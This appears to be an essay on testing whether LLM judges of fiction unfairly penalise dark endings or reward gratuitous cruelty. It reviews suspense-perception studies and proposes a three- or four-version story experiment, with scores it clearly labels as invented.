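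*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tests how judges react to cheerful, sad, angry and fearful tones. Those categories would suit fiction, but the paper describes a bias about responses in general. A judge is right to prefer a calm answer to a fearful one when someone asks how to fill in a tax form, but a reader may want fear in a ghost story. A judge could apply the same preference to both, but only a test on stories can show whether it does.

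*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested LLM judges for 12 kinds of bias and found that most, including strong ones, were still severely affected by many of these biases.

### Suspense that depends on what came before

*Do Language Models Agree with Humans Perceptions of Suspense in Stories?* (Matlin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated four psychological studies of suspense with language models in place of the human participants. The stories included James Bond scenes and E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman". The models, all old by now, rated each story or segment on the same scales that the people had used.

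The models rarely gave the same ratings as people, so Matlin and colleagues also checked whether the models and people agreed on which texts were above the middle of the scale. They agreed on every Bond scene, but people rated all of those scenes above the middle, so a model that called everything suspenseful would also have agreed with them.

The same problem probably affects two of the other studies. Llama 2 7B, one of the smaller models, got 68% of the segments right in one of them and 83% in "The Sandman", which is consistent with rating every segment as suspenseful. The averages for all the models were 69% and 81%, so most of them may have done little better than a model that gave every segment that rating.

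The models were fairly good at following whether suspense was rising or falling, but much less reliable at the points where it turned. They also missed suspense in passages that were tense only because of the story so far. Asking for ratings "in relation to the storyline so far" made no significant difference.

This weakness matters for the story of the man who betrays his brother. The dark version ends with the man eating dinner in a nice house, and the scene is dark because the reader remembers that he got the house by betraying his brother. Nothing in the scene itself is cruel, so a judge that reacts mainly to the words in front of it would find it pleasant.

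Matlin and colleagues then altered the texts from two of the studies in 11 ways. They shuffled sentences, swapped words for their antonyms, changed characters' names, added typing errors and encoded the text in a simple cipher, which they explained to the models. Most of the changes moved the average rating by less than a point. The researchers take this as evidence that models process suspense differently from people, who should find a garbled story less suspenseful.

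Nobody asked people to read the altered stories. The researchers assumed that human ratings would drop, which seems wrong for some of the changes. A Bond scene should be about as tense if the hero has another name. Another change replaced letters with near-identical characters, which the researchers themselves said people would barely notice. Scores should stay stable after changes like these. A stable score is suspicious only when the change would spoil the story, as shuffling its sentences would.

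One of the 11 changes comes close to softening the story. The researchers used a program to score the sentiment of each sentence, with 1 as the most positive, and removed every sentence that scored below 0.5. This should leave only the clearly cheerful sentences, but it would also leave holes in the plot. A lower rating could therefore be due to either the lost darkness or the broken plot.

One of the human studies that Matlin and colleagues repeated is a better model for an experiment on darkness. Delatorre and colleagues (2018) wrote versions of one short story with a good or bad ending, in a journalistic or novelistic style, and told some readers the ending in advance. They measured suspense, not literary quality, but they showed that researchers can vary a story's ending and style separately.

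None of these researchers softened or darkened a story and had expert judges score the versions, though such a study may exist. Xia and colleagues had LLMs rewrite the outcomes of human-written stories, but they largely assumed that the human versions were better, which is what an expert would need to judge.

### A proposal: three versions of one story

The following design is a proposal, and all its scores are invented. Each story in the experiment would have three versions:

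- **The original**, in which the man sells his brother's half of the farm, prospers, and sits down to dinner.
- **A softened version**, equally well written, in which he confesses and his brother forgives him.
- **A gratuitously cruel version**, in which he also tortures his brother's dog, for no reason that matters to the plot.

A sound test should rank the original first, and the order of the other two matters little. Without the cruel version, a test that simply gave points for suffering would look just as good as one that gave points for what the story needed. Heilig's results suggest this is a real danger with LLM judges.

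Suppose four tests each score 40 stories in all three versions, and get these averages out of 100:

| Test | Original | Softened | Gratuitously cruel | What the scores suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 70 | 68 | It penalises softening and needless cruelty |
| B | 78 | 78 | 77 | It is indifferent to both |
| C | 74 | 80 | 65 | It rewards softening |
| D | 76 | 70 | 82 | It rewards suffering of any kind |

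Training a model on test C's scores would teach it to write stories in which the man confesses, while training it on test D's scores would teach it to write stories in which the dog gets hurt.

The researcher should compare each story with its own softened version, so that it makes no difference if some of the 40 stories are better than others. If *s* is the standard deviation of those differences and *n* the number of stories, the 95% margin of error for the average difference is roughly

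margin = 1.96 × *s* / √*n*

With a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin for 40 stories is 3.1 points. The gaps between the original and softened versions on tests A, C and D are all much larger than that. Test B's difference of zero means only that the real difference is probably smaller than about 3 points.

That isn't precise enough for some tests. In EQ-Bench's rubric, a story that loses six of the 20 marks on the lightness and darkness item loses only 1.4 points from its total. The researcher would need about 200 stories to bring the margin down to 1.4. With fewer, they could easily conclude that softening a story doesn't affect its score, even if the judge had marked it down on the one item meant to measure this. Recording the score for each item as well as the total would help.

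Moral ambiguity would need a separate test, since the betrayal in the brother story isn't ambiguous. A researcher could take a story like "Hills Like White Elephants" and add one sentence in which the narrator says that the man is being selfish. The events would stay the same and the story would be no less sad, but the reader would no longer have to decide who is right. This is a much smaller edit than a new ending. Experts might still reasonably object that the sentence is clumsy, because spelling out the moral is bad writing in a story like this.

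### Problems with the proposal

Rewriting a story to make it less dark can also make its prose worse. The original ending may have gone through ten drafts, while the confession that replaces it may have been written in an afternoon by someone who didn't believe in it. The softened version could then score lower because of its prose rather than its missing darkness.

A fourth version would measure this. The writer of the softened ending would also rewrite the dinner scene in new words, keeping everything that happens in it. Suppose this rewritten dinner averages 73 on both test A and test B, 5 points below the original. The results now look different:

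| Test | Original | Rewritten but still dark | Softened | Effect of rewriting | Effect of softening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 73 | 70 | −5 | −3 |
| B | 78 | 73 | 78 | −5 | +5 |

The fourth version shows that most of test A's apparent penalty for softening was a penalty for weaker prose. The remaining 3 points are within the margin of error for 40 stories. The fourth version also shows that test B rewards softening by enough to offset the points lost to the rewrite, which is why its scores had seemed unaffected.

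Judges may also know the original story. If the villagers in "The Lottery" put down their stones and go home, any editor will recognise the change and probably resent it. LLMs recognise famous works too. In Moëll's study, DeepSeek named the author or work for four of the five literary classics it was classifying. The classics averaged 9.3 over five runs, against 7.8 for new passages that imitated the same authors. Some of that gap must reflect a real difference in quality, since a researcher wrote the imitations and writers such as Toni Morrison wrote the classics, but recognition could account for part of it.

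Test stories would avoid this as long as they stayed unpublished. After Heilig put details of a similar experiment online in August 2025, he noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". The Star reports that he suspected someone at OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognise them. A model could learn to recognise the brother and his dinner too.

Even with new stories, a judge who reads two versions of one story will guess what the experiment is about, so each expert should see only one version of each story. With four versions and three experts per version, the experiment needs 12 experts, each reading 40 stories. At the TTCW's rates of about $20 and half an hour per reading, it would cost $9,600 and take 240 hours of reading. LLM judges are easier to use because the researcher can start a new conversation for every version.

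The hardest problem is that experts may disagree about what a story needs. One editor might find the unpunished betrayal brave, while another might find it a glib way to avoid sentimentality. The request for the brother story makes clear which ending fits, but many requests don't.

A second panel could read the originals beforehand and say whether each one depends on its dark ending. Keeping only the stories they agree on would give the clearest results, but a test could pass on those obvious cases and still fail on subtler ones. It would be better to keep the disputed stories too and report them separately. If six out of ten editors prefer the dinner and four the confession, an LLM judge that chooses the confession every time is getting something wrong.
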